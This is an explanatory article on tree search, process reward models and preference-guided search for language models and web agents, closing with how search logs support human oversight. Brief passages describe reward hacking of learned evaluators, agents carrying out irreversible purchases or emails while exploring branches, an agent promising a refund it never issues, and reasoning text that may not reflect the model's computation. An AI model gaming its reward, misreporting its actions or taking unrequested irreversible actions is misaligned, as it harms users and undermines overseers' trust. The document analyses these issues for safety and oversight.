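AlphaMath, published in 2024, needs only questions and final answers, with no written solutions from people or stronger models. The policy and the value model share one 7-billion-parameter network. The search scores a finished solution +1 if its answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't, then averages these scores back up the tree to produce training targets for the value model. This is close to AlphaZero's method, except that the search scores results against a known answer instead of by the rules of a game.

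After three rounds, the model solved about 54% of MATH problems by itself and about 66% with beam search guided by its value estimates. Its solutions could include Python code, which ran during the search. Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't show that the model chose the right calculation.

In Microsoft's rStar-Math (2025), each step consists of a sentence and a piece of Python, and the search discards the step if the code fails to run. This removes some broken steps, but code can run and still be wrong, as when `12 * 2` gives the wrong price for twelve pens. rStar-Math therefore still needs the answer key to separate good paths from bad ones.

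rStar-Math treats the values from its rollouts as too noisy to use as exact scores, so it trains the evaluator on pairs of steps, contrasting those with high values against those with low ones. The paper calls the evaluator a process preference model, but the preferences come from how often a step led to the right answer, not from human judgments.

rStar-Math ran four rounds of search and training on 747,000 problems. In the first round, a much larger language model wrote the solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 58.8% on MATH with a single answer. After training, it scored about 78% without search and 90.0% with a search that chose among 64 solutions. Roughly 19 points of the gain therefore came from training and 12 from search and selection.

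GPT-4 wrote some of rStar-Math's problems and supplied their reference answers. The researchers kept one of these problems if at least three of ten GPT-4 solutions agreed on the answer, and they counted a solution as correct if it matched that answer. If GPT-4 repeatedly made the same error, the wrong answer could therefore enter the training data as correct.

### DeepSearch: tree search inside reinforcement learning

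*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds tree search to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The checker gives each finished path +1 or −1, and every step value in the tree comes from those results rather than from a process reward model.

If the search finds no right answer, the program backs up −1 along the wrong solution that the language model wrote with the least uncertainty. This is meant to correct confident mistakes. In tests, it gave an average accuracy of 62.95%, compared with 62.09% when the program picked a wrong solution at random.

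The backup rule gives more credit to later steps. In a correct five-step solution, the steps receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If a wrong solution later passes through some of the same steps, those steps keep their positive values because they have already led to a right answer. A false statement therefore earns positive credit here too if the solution still reaches the right answer.

DeepSearch also picks the next step to expand by comparing all the unexpanded steps in the tree at once, instead of walking down from the root branch by branch. It ranks them mainly by the value of the step before each one, with a small bonus for depth. On 1,200 very hard problems, this raised the average reward from −0.82 to −0.65. If every path scores either +1 or −1, the share of correct solutions rose from about 9% to about 18%.

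Searching takes a lot of computation, so the program searches for solutions only to problems that the language model solves less than a quarter of the time. It also stores correct solutions so that it doesn't have to find them again.

The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through long reinforcement learning and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above.

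| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70% |
| Basic tree search | 60.27% |
| New backup rule | 61.38% |
| Separate credit for each step | 61.85% |
| Credit measured against the tree's average result | 62.32% |
| Comparison of steps across the whole tree | 62.95% |

Training with basic tree search made the model worse, even when the result of every path was checked for correctness. How the program turns results into step values matters a lot. Wu and colleagues credit the last change with the largest improvement, but in their figures it added 0.63 points and the new backup rule added 1.11.

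DeepSearch took 330 GPU-hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning for about the same time reached 61.78%, and extending it to 1,883 GPU-hours raised that only to 62.02%. This comparison is fair and favours search by about a percentage point. The paper also claims a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the 24,000 GPU-hours used to produce the starting model, which is misleading because DeepSearch builds on that model.

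After training, the DeepSearch model answers with a single chain of reasoning and does no search, whereas AlphaZero still builds a tree for every move it plays. The search trees used to train the DeepSearch model were built for other problems.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs and tree search

The Chinese developer DeepSeek got much larger gains without tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model, R1-Zero, with rewards from fixed rules. A program compared mathematical answers with the key and ran code against test cases, and a smaller rule checked the output's format.

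For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. GRPO applies the same number to every token in a solution, so it doesn't credit each step separately, as a tree can. Training with GRPO still raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a vote among several answers.

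DeepSeek had tried both alternatives. It found three problems with PRMs:

- General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step.
- Judging whether a step is correct is hard. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A learned PRM invites reward hacking, which is over-optimisation during training. Retraining the PRM to keep up costs more compute and complicates the whole process.

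These objections are about training at scale. DeepSeek accepts that a PRM can help to rank finished answers or guide a search.

DeepSeek's experiment with MCTS followed the loop described above. The language model marked its steps with tags, a value model guided the search, and DeepSeek trained both models on the results. DeepSeek points out that the space of possible text is vastly larger than the space of moves in chess, so it limited how far the search could expand each node. The search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The value model was a more basic problem, because it guides every step and DeepSeek found it hard to train a precise one. Without a better value model, the next round of search didn't improve.

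DeepSeek concedes that MCTS can improve answers during inference when paired with a pre-trained value model, but it could not use MCTS to make the model keep improving through its own searches. This result is compatible with rStar-Math, whose four rounds used known answers, code and a large model to get started, and with the small gains from DeepSearch, which began with a strong model.

DeepSeek also limited its use of learned rewards in the final stage of R1's training. It used preference models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

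R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches within one chain of reasoning, without a search program. The same behaviour in another company's model is therefore not evidence that its developers used tree search or a PRM. Finding out whether they did requires their own account of the training.

### Did DeepSeek use the wrong selection rule?

One objection is that DeepSeek's search failed because it chose branches using UCT instead of PUCT. Ayush Tambde raises this in a blog post, *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026), and credits the argument to Finbarr Timbers. PUCT, AlphaZero's rule, wastes fewer passes on unlikely steps because it uses the policy's probabilities.

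Tambde tested a PUCT search with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The language model learned from the search results through reinforcement learning (PPO) and then answered without search. A Korean-language summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, gives these results:

| Training method | Countdown accuracy |
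|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Best-of-N | 7.7% |
| CISPO, a reinforcement learning method without search | 8.4% |
| Tree search | 11.3% |

The true signal in this experiment comes from a program that calculates what an expression equals. A right-or-wrong reward made training unstable, so Tambde gave partial credit for near misses. With a target of 100, an expression equal to 90 received a reward of 0.8. The accuracy figures count only exact solutions.

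This result makes the objection plausible, but it doesn't show that PUCT would have made DeepSeek's experiment succeed. Tambde first found little difference between tree search and GRPO on GSM8K, then moved to a puzzle that suits search better. He also acknowledged, in a discussion of the post, that MCTS uses more compute than GRPO to produce each training sample. He didn't run the same search with UCT, which would have tested the selection rule directly.

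*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* found that accuracy under PUCT fell with larger budgets and recovered under a different rule. The policy still influences UCT when the language model samples the candidates, because steps the policy rates as probable are more likely to be in the tree. Most importantly, a selection rule only determines where the search uses its passes. It doesn't make the value model better at judging which steps are good, and that was DeepSeek's main difficulty.

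### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. It writes proofs in the proof assistant Lean, which checks each one.

In AlphaProof's search tree, each state is what remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic, a short command that simplifies the goal or splits it into parts. Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that don't apply, so invalid steps can't enter the tree, though they can in a search over ordinary text. If a tactic splits the goal, the search has to prove every part. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

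A 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left. As in AlphaZero, the search uses both outputs, and the network then learns from the search results. Lean determines the final result and, unlike an answer key, accepts a solution only if every step is valid.

AlphaZero could generate unlimited games to train on, but few mathematical problems have been written in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on the successful attempts. Many translations were inaccurate, but they did less harm than wrong reference answers would, because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still a valid proof of a different theorem.

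For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the training loop again at test time. It generates many variants of the problem, some easier than the original, and trains on them before returning to the original. The variants provide problems of suitable difficulty, much as self-play provides suitable opponents.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The computation took up to three days for a single problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

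People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. In the pen problem, for example, a translator might write the price of one pen as 2/3 and declare it a whole number. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 2/3 becomes 0, and Lean will accept a proof that twelve pens cost nothing. Someone who understands both the question and the code still has to compare them.

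Lean guarantees that a finished proof establishes its formal statement, but this guarantee also doesn't cover the scores in the search tree. Those scores are predictions by AlphaProof's network of how hard a goal will be to prove, and the search may neglect a goal because the prediction is wrong.

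## Searching where no answer key exists

Most requests to a language model come without an answer key or a proof checker. No program can check whether a chatbot gave good advice about a family argument, or whether an agent (a language model that acts through a browser or other tools) handled a complaint well. A tree search can still run if a learned evaluator supplies every score. But an agent's search steps may have real effects, and for open-ended writing, the evaluator usually predicts what people will like.

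### Best-first search over web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built an early tree search for web agents. Each node is a page that the agent has reached, and each branch is an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a box. The search works like this:

1. The program takes the most promising page from a list of pages that it has reached but not yet scored.
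2. The evaluator scores that page, given the task and the pages before it.
3. If the score passes a threshold, or the program has scored 20 pages, the search stops and the agent goes to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, the language model proposes up to five actions. The program carries out each one and adds the resulting pages to the list, ranked for now by the score of the page they came from.
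5. The program returns to step 1.

Pages that the search passes over stay on the list, so it can come back to them later, which beam search can't do.

Koh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluator instead of training one. They showed it the task and screenshots and asked whether the agent had succeeded (worth 1), was on the way to success (0.5) or had failed (0). The score is the average of 20 such judgements. For example, four judgements of success, ten of progress and six of failure give 0.45.

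The tests used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena, which adds 910 tasks that involve images. A program checks whether the agent completed each task, but the search normally has no access to that check. With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. A test on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks is still useful because it changed only the evaluator:

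| Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker open model, 20 judgements | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check | 43.5% |

Replacing GPT-4o's judgements with the true check added 6.5 points. Even then, more than half the tasks failed, mostly because the search didn't reach a successful page within its limits.

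Koh and colleagues also let the agent make several complete attempts and used the same evaluator to pick one. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search reached 32.0% with a budget equal to about five attempts, which put it only four tasks ahead, and 37.0% with a larger budget.

### Monte Carlo tree search over actions

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, applied MCTS to agents. Their method, LATS, chooses branches by the UCT formula, carries out several proposed actions from the chosen state, and scores each new state $s$ after seeing how the environment responded:

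$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s).$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is a rating from the prompted language model, and $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is higher for actions that the model proposed repeatedly. The search then continues to the end of an attempt and backs up the final reward. If the attempt failed, the language model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which is included in later prompts.

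On WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products, the agent has to buy an item that matches a description. With GPT-3.5 on 50 instructions, LATS bought a fully matching item 38% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of 30 attempts without tree search, a difference of three instructions. The average score for matching the requested features improved more clearly, from 59.1 without tree search to 75.9 with LATS.

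However, LATS had an answer key during these searches. WebShop returned the true reward at the end of each attempt, and in a separate test on factual questions, the environment indicated whether the agent's answer was correct. A real shop confirms that an order went through, but not that it was the right order.

The programming experiments are closer to ordinary use. The language model wrote four tests for each problem, and the search rewarded each program according to the share of those tests it passed. Zhou and colleagues checked only the final choice against the real tests. LATS solved 83.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 56.9% for a single attempt. LATS could try up to 40 programs per problem, but the result still suggests that a search can benefit from imperfect tests that the model writes itself.

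### Trying an action means doing it

Zhou and colleagues point out that for many language tasks, a program can restore an earlier state by copying the earlier text back into the prompt. But changing the prompt doesn't change a website's record of what the agent did. Zhou and colleagues list the ability to return to earlier states as an assumption of their method.

Koh and colleagues' program backtracks by resetting the whole site and repeating the earlier actions, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the position on the page. This works on a test copy, but resetting a live site can't undo an email that has already been delivered. The program carries out five actions for each page it expands, so a search with a 20-page budget can perform nearly 100 actions, including those it later rejects.

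Picking among complete attempts handles irreversible actions worse than tree search does, because every attempt has to finish, including any purchase, before the evaluator can score it. A tree search can stop before the purchase. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise irreversible actions, or writing rules that keep the agent off certain pages.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built this distinction into the search. They separate temporary state, such as an open menu, from persistent state, such as an order in the shop's database. An action that changes persistent state counts as destructive. The program handles it in four stages:

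- **Before the action.** A simple rule flags most buttons, and the Enter key, as possibly destructive. It treats links and buttons with labels such as "search" as safe.
- **Choosing when to act.** The search tries safe actions first and puts off flagged ones until they seem justified.
- **After the action.** The program inspects the browser's network traffic. Requests that only fetch data suggest that nothing changed, while requests that submit or delete data suggest that something did.
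- **After a confirmed change.** The program marks all earlier pages as invalid and starts a new tree from the current page.

Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive. False alarms do little harm because they only delay an action. A miss is more serious because the later check can detect the change but can't reverse it. A link that cancels a subscription with one click would probably get past the first rule.

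Going back can also fail even if no action was destructive, because a page may have changed since the last visit. The program retraces its path in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If any page differs, the program abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab alone.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks. Its lead over Koh and colleagues' 19.2% doesn't measure the value of better search, since the agents also differ in many other ways. Dihan and colleagues' own step-by-step comparison, on 155 of the tasks, is more informative. Each row adds to the one above:

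| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 74 |
| Several proposed actions, with invalid and duplicate ones removed | 85 |
| Plain tree search | 80 |
| Handling of destructive actions, and saved pages to return to | 80 |
| Priorities that change with the situation | 91 |
| Retracing the path in a second tab | 93 |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. With the full search, the agent completed eight more tasks than the best version without search, a gain of about five percentage points. Most of that gain came from changing how the program ranked actions. Handling destructive actions didn't by itself increase the number of completed tasks, but a success rate doesn't measure the harm it prevents.

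### Real sites, copies and simulations

An agent can avoid unwanted purchases by searching somewhere other than the live site:

| Where the search runs | How it tries an action | How it goes back | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | Performs the action | Revisits pages, if the site allows it | A rejected branch has already sent or bought something |
| Private copy of the site | Performs the action on the copy | Resets the copy | The copy differs from the live site |
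| World model | Has a model predict the next page | Returns to a stored page | The prediction is wrong |

A world model predicts what an action will lead to. *WebSynthesis* (2025) runs MCTS entirely inside one. The language model proposes at least three actions, the world model generates the page each would produce, and a PRM scores each action using the predicted page and the user's request. The resulting runs serve as training data for web agents. Because the search is simulated, a bad prediction can't trigger a real action such as placing an order, but an agent trained on it can learn something false.

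Prediction errors add up along a branch. If the world model gets the important parts of a page right 95% of the time, all five pages of a five-action branch are right only 77% of the time. The evaluator may then give a high score to a page that the real site would never show.

*WebSynthesis* also stores predicted pages so that two branches that reach the same web address get the same content. This prevents some contradictions but could create others. For example, a shopping basket usually has the same address before and after the agent adds an item, so the stored page may be out of date.

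A copy of the site avoids most of these errors because real software computes the next page. Code, spreadsheets and a company's own systems are often easy to copy. But neither a copy nor a world model includes the other people involved, so an agent can test whether a form accepts a complaint but can only predict how the recipient will reply.

### Training process reward models for agents

A developer can train an agent's PRM in much the same way as one for mathematics. *AgentRM* (2025) builds a search tree for each training task, estimates how much reward follows from each state, and trains the evaluator on those estimates. The tasks come from WebShop and two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of science experiments. All three score finished attempts automatically, so the evaluator has an answer key during training, though it will later work without one.

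Labels take much more work to produce for agents than for mathematics. Eight rollouts from each step of a 20-step run require 160 further runs, each with its own calls to websites or search engines, and the program has to restore the right state before each one. *ARBOR* (2026), which studies information-seeking agents, calls this overhead prohibitive. It also argues that "correct" and "incorrect" are poor labels for search steps, because a query can be vague or repetitive without being wrong.

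*ARBOR* instead scores the agent's behaviour against written criteria, which it stores and reuses. These scores matter most when every attempt at a task has the same outcome. If all 16 attempts fail, a reward based on the final answer is the same for each, so the agent can't learn from it which came closest. Scores based on the criteria can still differ, but they measure how well the agent searched and don't test whether the search led to the truth.

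Some newer agents choose the next branch of the tree themselves instead of following a fixed rule. *TreeFlex* (2026) trains such agents on research questions and software repairs. An agent gets a reward of 1 if a judge marks its answer correct or its repair passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. It can lose points for certain poor steps, but it gets no reward for visiting more nodes or building a tree of a particular shape. The main signal is a checkable result, as in the mathematical systems.

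### Searching for text that people prefer

Developers often already have an evaluator for open-ended text. Training a chatbot on people's preferences with PPO also produces a value model, which predicts from an unfinished response the reward the finished one will get. Most developers discard this model after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide MCTS, with each token as a step.

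PPO's reward for token $t$ has two parts:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(\text{whole text}).$$

The first part penalises the trained model, $p_\theta$, for giving a token a higher probability than the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$, does. With $\beta = 0.15$, doubling a token's probability lowers the reward by about 0.10. The second part is the reward model's score, which is added only at the last token, $T$. The search includes the penalty where possible, to discourage strange text that scores well.

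Rewards of this kind can reach double digits, which caused a problem for the PUCT formula. If unvisited branches start at zero, one visit that returns a score of 20 can keep the search on the same branch. Liu and colleagues therefore start each new branch at the value of its parent state.

They had text judged in different ways for different tasks. In one, a GPT-2 model had to continue a negative passage in a positive tone, or the reverse. By an automatic measure, search raised the share of suitably positive continuations from 52% to 87%. Selecting the best of 50 samples with the reward model reached 72%. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of texts, one written with search and one without, with three workers judging each pair:

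| Crowdworkers' choice | Positive tone: without search | Positive tone: with search | Negative tone: without search | Negative tone: with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the requested tone | 27% | 49% | 29% | 47% |
| More fluent | 37% | 50% | 44% | 34% |
| More relevant to the passage | 44% | 37% | 50% | 30% |

People agreed that search improved the tone. But they found its continuations less relevant whether the tone was positive or negative, and less fluent when it was negative. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, which doesn't measure relevance, so only the penalty for unlikely tokens helped keep the continuations relevant.

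The chatbot experiment used a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Search raised the average reward by only 0.04, but the win rate in human comparisons was 5 points higher with search. The paper doesn't describe the human raters or say how many comparisons they made. The experiment also left out the penalty for unlikely tokens during search, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the risk of exploiting the reward model. A similar test by Feng and colleagues used no human judges.

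### Open-ended questions

*Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses paragraphs as steps. A language model writes several answers to a question, and an existing reward model scores them. MCTS then searches for a better answer, passing the reward model's scores back up the tree. It stops when an answer scores 30% above the best of the first batch, or after 20 passes.

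Chan and colleagues trained new language models on the answers that the search found. They also used the trees to train a PRM, called PRM+, on two targets for each paragraph. One is the expected final score from that point. The other is an equal share of the final score, so each paragraph of a four-paragraph answer that scored 1.2 gets 0.3, even if one contains a false claim. A small network, trained on preference comparisons, sets the weights of the two predictions.

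A GPT model judged the answers to open-ended questions. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, before and after a correction for length:

| Source of the training answers | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 17.8% | 19.5% |
| Best of the first batch | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Tree search | 25.0% | 23.1% |

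The correction cuts tree search's lead over the best of the first batch from 4.5 points to 1.1, so much of the original lead seems to come from longer answers, which automatic judges tend to favour. Tree search also used more computation than the first batch. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT judge, tree search led by three points.

PRM+ outperformed several outcome reward models at choosing among up to 16 answers. It also guided beam search better than a public PRM from Skywork, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the Skywork model's training in other subjects. These results are useful for showing how well PRM+ predicts an automatic judge's choices. They would be stronger evidence about answer quality if people had judged the same answers, because two learned models can share a bias toward long or confident answers.

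### Why a preference is not a game result

These searches use a preference score where a game search would use the game's result. Playing out a chess position can settle a disagreement about it, but if two out of three raters prefer one answer to another, no further test shows that the third rater was wrong. A preference model trained on such votes learns a score gap of 0.69 between the two answers, which corresponds to a 67% chance of the first being preferred, and a search using that model will favor the answer the majority preferred.

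Sometimes no set of scores can represent the raters' combined preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that gives each answer a single number can't reproduce this cycle. It fits the votes best by scoring all three answers the same, so the search can't use the scores to choose among them.

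Raters also judge only what they can see. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice can tell which is clearer and kinder, but may not know which is right. They may change their minds after trying the advice, but the training data will still contain their first opinion.

Finally, the end of a text gives much less evidence of success than the end of a game. A search over text treats a branch as complete when the language model stops writing, but the reader may act on the answer for months afterwards. AlphaZero's training uses lost games to correct its evaluator, but a preference model that overrates an answer stays uncorrected unless someone collects new judgements.

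### A refund handled two ways

Suppose a shop has charged a customer £40 twice for one kettle, and the customer asks for the money back. The shop's agent considers two replies:

- **A:** "I'm so sorry, that must have been really frustrating! You'll have your £40 back within five days." The agent then closes the case.
- **B:** "I need the last four digits of your card to issue the refund." The agent waits for the digits and submits the refund form.

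The preference model was trained on choices by people who read such replies and picked the more pleasant one. It scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.6, which predicts that 80% of raters would choose A. As a prediction of preferences, this is probably accurate.

More search doesn't help. If the two replies are equally likely under the policy, both branches start at 1.3, and later steps keep returning the same scores, PUCT with $c = 1$ sends nine of the first ten passes to A. The tree then shows strong and consistent support for the reply under which nobody submits the form.

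Five days later, the customer has no money and would now prefer B. But a month later, the customer's bank might notice the duplicate charge and reverse it, and B would then have cost the shop £40 that it didn't owe. Which reply was better depends on when someone asks and whether they ask the customer or the shop.

A program can easily solve part of this problem by checking the shop's records for a refund, so that the search can reject any branch that promises one without issuing it. But the agent can't submit the refund form just to test a branch, because that may pay the customer. It needs either a copy of the payment system to test on or a rule that blocks payments until it has chosen a branch.

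### When the preference is the goal

For some requests, the system's goal is to satisfy people's preferences. If someone wants a funnier wedding toast, the version they find funnier is better, and there is no hidden fact for the evaluator to miss. A preference model can still misjudge that person's taste, or unusual text that a search finds, but the person can read the result and decide.

Developers can also test a preference model against judgements it wasn't trained on. They can ask new raters to compare answers produced with and without search, without revealing which is which. If the model's scores predict that the answers produced with search will win 80% of the comparisons, but raters prefer them in only 60%, the search is finding text that the model overrates. Repeating the test at several search budgets shows when to limit the search, as it does with an answer key.

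Small improvements take many comparisons to confirm. If search wins 52.5% of comparisons and loses 47.5%, its lead is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent comparisons. The lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,600 comparisons.

New raters who see the same text as the old ones will miss the same consequences. In the refund example, they would choose A and confirm the preference model's prediction. The shop would learn more by asking customers again after a month. These answers arrive slowly, and there may be too few to train an evaluator, but they can show whether people are still glad of the replies they liked at first.

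## Reading the search tree for oversight

Asking customers again after a month may show whether an agent handled their complaints well, but a manager who has to approve a decision today can judge it only from what the system recorded. If the agent used tree search, the record can include the options it rejected as well as the one it chose. A reviewer might ask four different things about such a record:

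- Why did the search program keep this branch?
- Why did the evaluator score it highly?
- Why did the language model propose these options and not others?
- Does the text of a step reflect the computation that produced it?

A good log lets a reviewer work out exactly why the program kept a branch. The other questions on the list require experiments on the models, and the answers may still be incomplete.

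### What to log

A beam search has no further use for a branch once it drops it, so a program written only for speed may throw away the very alternatives a reviewer wants to see. A log for oversight should contain:

- the original prompt and the full text of every candidate step, including duplicates that the program merged
- the prior of each candidate, meaning the probability the policy gave it or how often it came up among the samples
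- every score the evaluator returned, before the program combined or rescaled it, along with any written critique
- visit counts and mean values in MCTS, recorded pass by pass
- every pruned branch, with its score and the round in which the program dropped it
- the exact versions of the policy and the evaluator
- the search settings, such as the selection rule, its constants, the beam width and the random seed.

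The settings belong in the log because the same scores can lead to different choices under different settings. Under the UCT rule, a step with a mean value of 0.6 after eight visits ranks above one with 0.5 after two visits if the exploration constant is 0.1 (0.65 to 0.61), but below it if the constant is 1 (1.14 to 1.57). Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* that UCT often performed poorly because earlier systems had usually left the constant at 1 without testing other values.

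Their own program shows why reviewers also need the raw scores. It adds up three rewards after rescaling each to $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward's values so far. A raw reward of 0.6 becomes 1.0 when the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.5 if the mean later rises to 0.55 and the standard deviation stays the same. A reviewer who had only the totals couldn't tell whether a change came from a better step or from the rescaling.

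### Why did the program keep this branch?

In external search, a reviewer can check the program's choices with arithmetic. If a beam search kept a step that scored 0.71 and dropped one that scored 0.64, the reviewer can check the scores against the beam width. For MCTS, the reviewer replays the passes in order and applies the selection formula at each selection. If the program chose at random in proportion to visit counts, the reviewer also needs the random seed.

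A reviewer can use the same numbers to see how close the decision was. Suppose a branch has five evaluations, four of 0.5 and one of 0.98. Its mean is 0.596, but without the high score it would be 0.5. If the rival branch has a mean of 0.55, the decision depended on one call to the evaluator, and the reviewer can start by reading the step that scored 0.98.

This explanation is exact, but it covers only the program. It shows that the search followed its rule, which it would also have done with bad scores.

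### Why did the evaluator score it highly?

The reward model's scores contain most of what a reviewer wants to know. In tests on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, Gao and colleagues found that their search's success depended almost entirely on the reward model.

A PRM that returns a single number gives no reasons for it, and the reasons a generative PRM writes may not be the ones that determined its score. Gao and colleagues describe their three rewards as highly interpretable, and each is clearly defined. The first measures how far a large language model's predictions differ from a small one's, the second is the probability the large model gave the step, and the third comes from asking the model whether its answer is good. These definitions explain what each reward measures, but not why the large model gave the step a high probability or whether the step was right.

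AlphaZero has the same gap between a readable tree and an unreadable evaluator, and researchers had to study the network itself to narrow it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that chess players use, such as material, king safety and threats. They calculated the value $c$ of each concept in about 100,000 positions from human games. Then they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts this value from the network's internal activations $z$ at one layer:

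$$\hat{c} = w^{\top} z + b, \qquad r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}.$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average $\bar{c}$ every time. A probe on the tenth layer of a trained network could reach an $r^2$ above 0.75 when predicting the overall score that the Stockfish 8 program gives a position. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, but they did badly on some simpler concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour.

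A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to rate the position. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. They also studied the network without the search, so their results don't explain why AlphaZero favored one line over another in a given search tree.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did use the tree. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and a line that it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two:

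$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, which favours simple directions. If AlphaZero chose the line because it *avoids* something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions found this way were useless as explanations. The researchers kept one only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest because they were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the remaining concepts and afterwards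 found AlphaZero's moves more often. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

Schut and colleagues used the search tree to choose which lines to compare. To find the reason one line was preferred over another, they also needed access to the network, two rounds of filtering and some of the world's best players. A developer could try the same method on a PRM, using steps that a search kept and dropped. But written reasoning covers far more subjects than chess and has no ready-made list of concepts like the one in Stockfish's evaluation function.

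### Why did the language model propose these options?

The log records how often the policy proposed each step, but not why. Steps it never proposed don't appear in the tree. If a shop's agent considers five replies to a complaint and none involves checking the payment record, the reviewer has to notice the omission on their own.

More sampling can show whether the omission was bad luck. Suppose the reviewer draws another 200 proposals from the same version of the policy, and four of them check the payment record. The policy then proposes this step about 2% of the time, and five samples will miss it 90% of the time. If none of the 200 proposals checks the record, the policy probably proposes the step less than 1.5% of the time, and the search would rarely have found it even with a much larger budget.

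The reviewer can also write the missing step by hand and have the evaluator score it. A high score means the search failed because of the policy. A low score means the evaluator would have rejected the step anyway, so changing the policy alone wouldn't have helped.

### Does the text reflect the computation?

A language model produces each step through a large calculation that the log doesn't contain. The text it writes may describe that calculation accurately, or it may give plausible reasoning for an answer the model reached another way. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

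External search guarantees that the text of each step has some effect, because the evaluator scores it and the language model continues from it. But the model also sees the original question every time it writes a step, so it can reach the same answer whatever the earlier steps contain.

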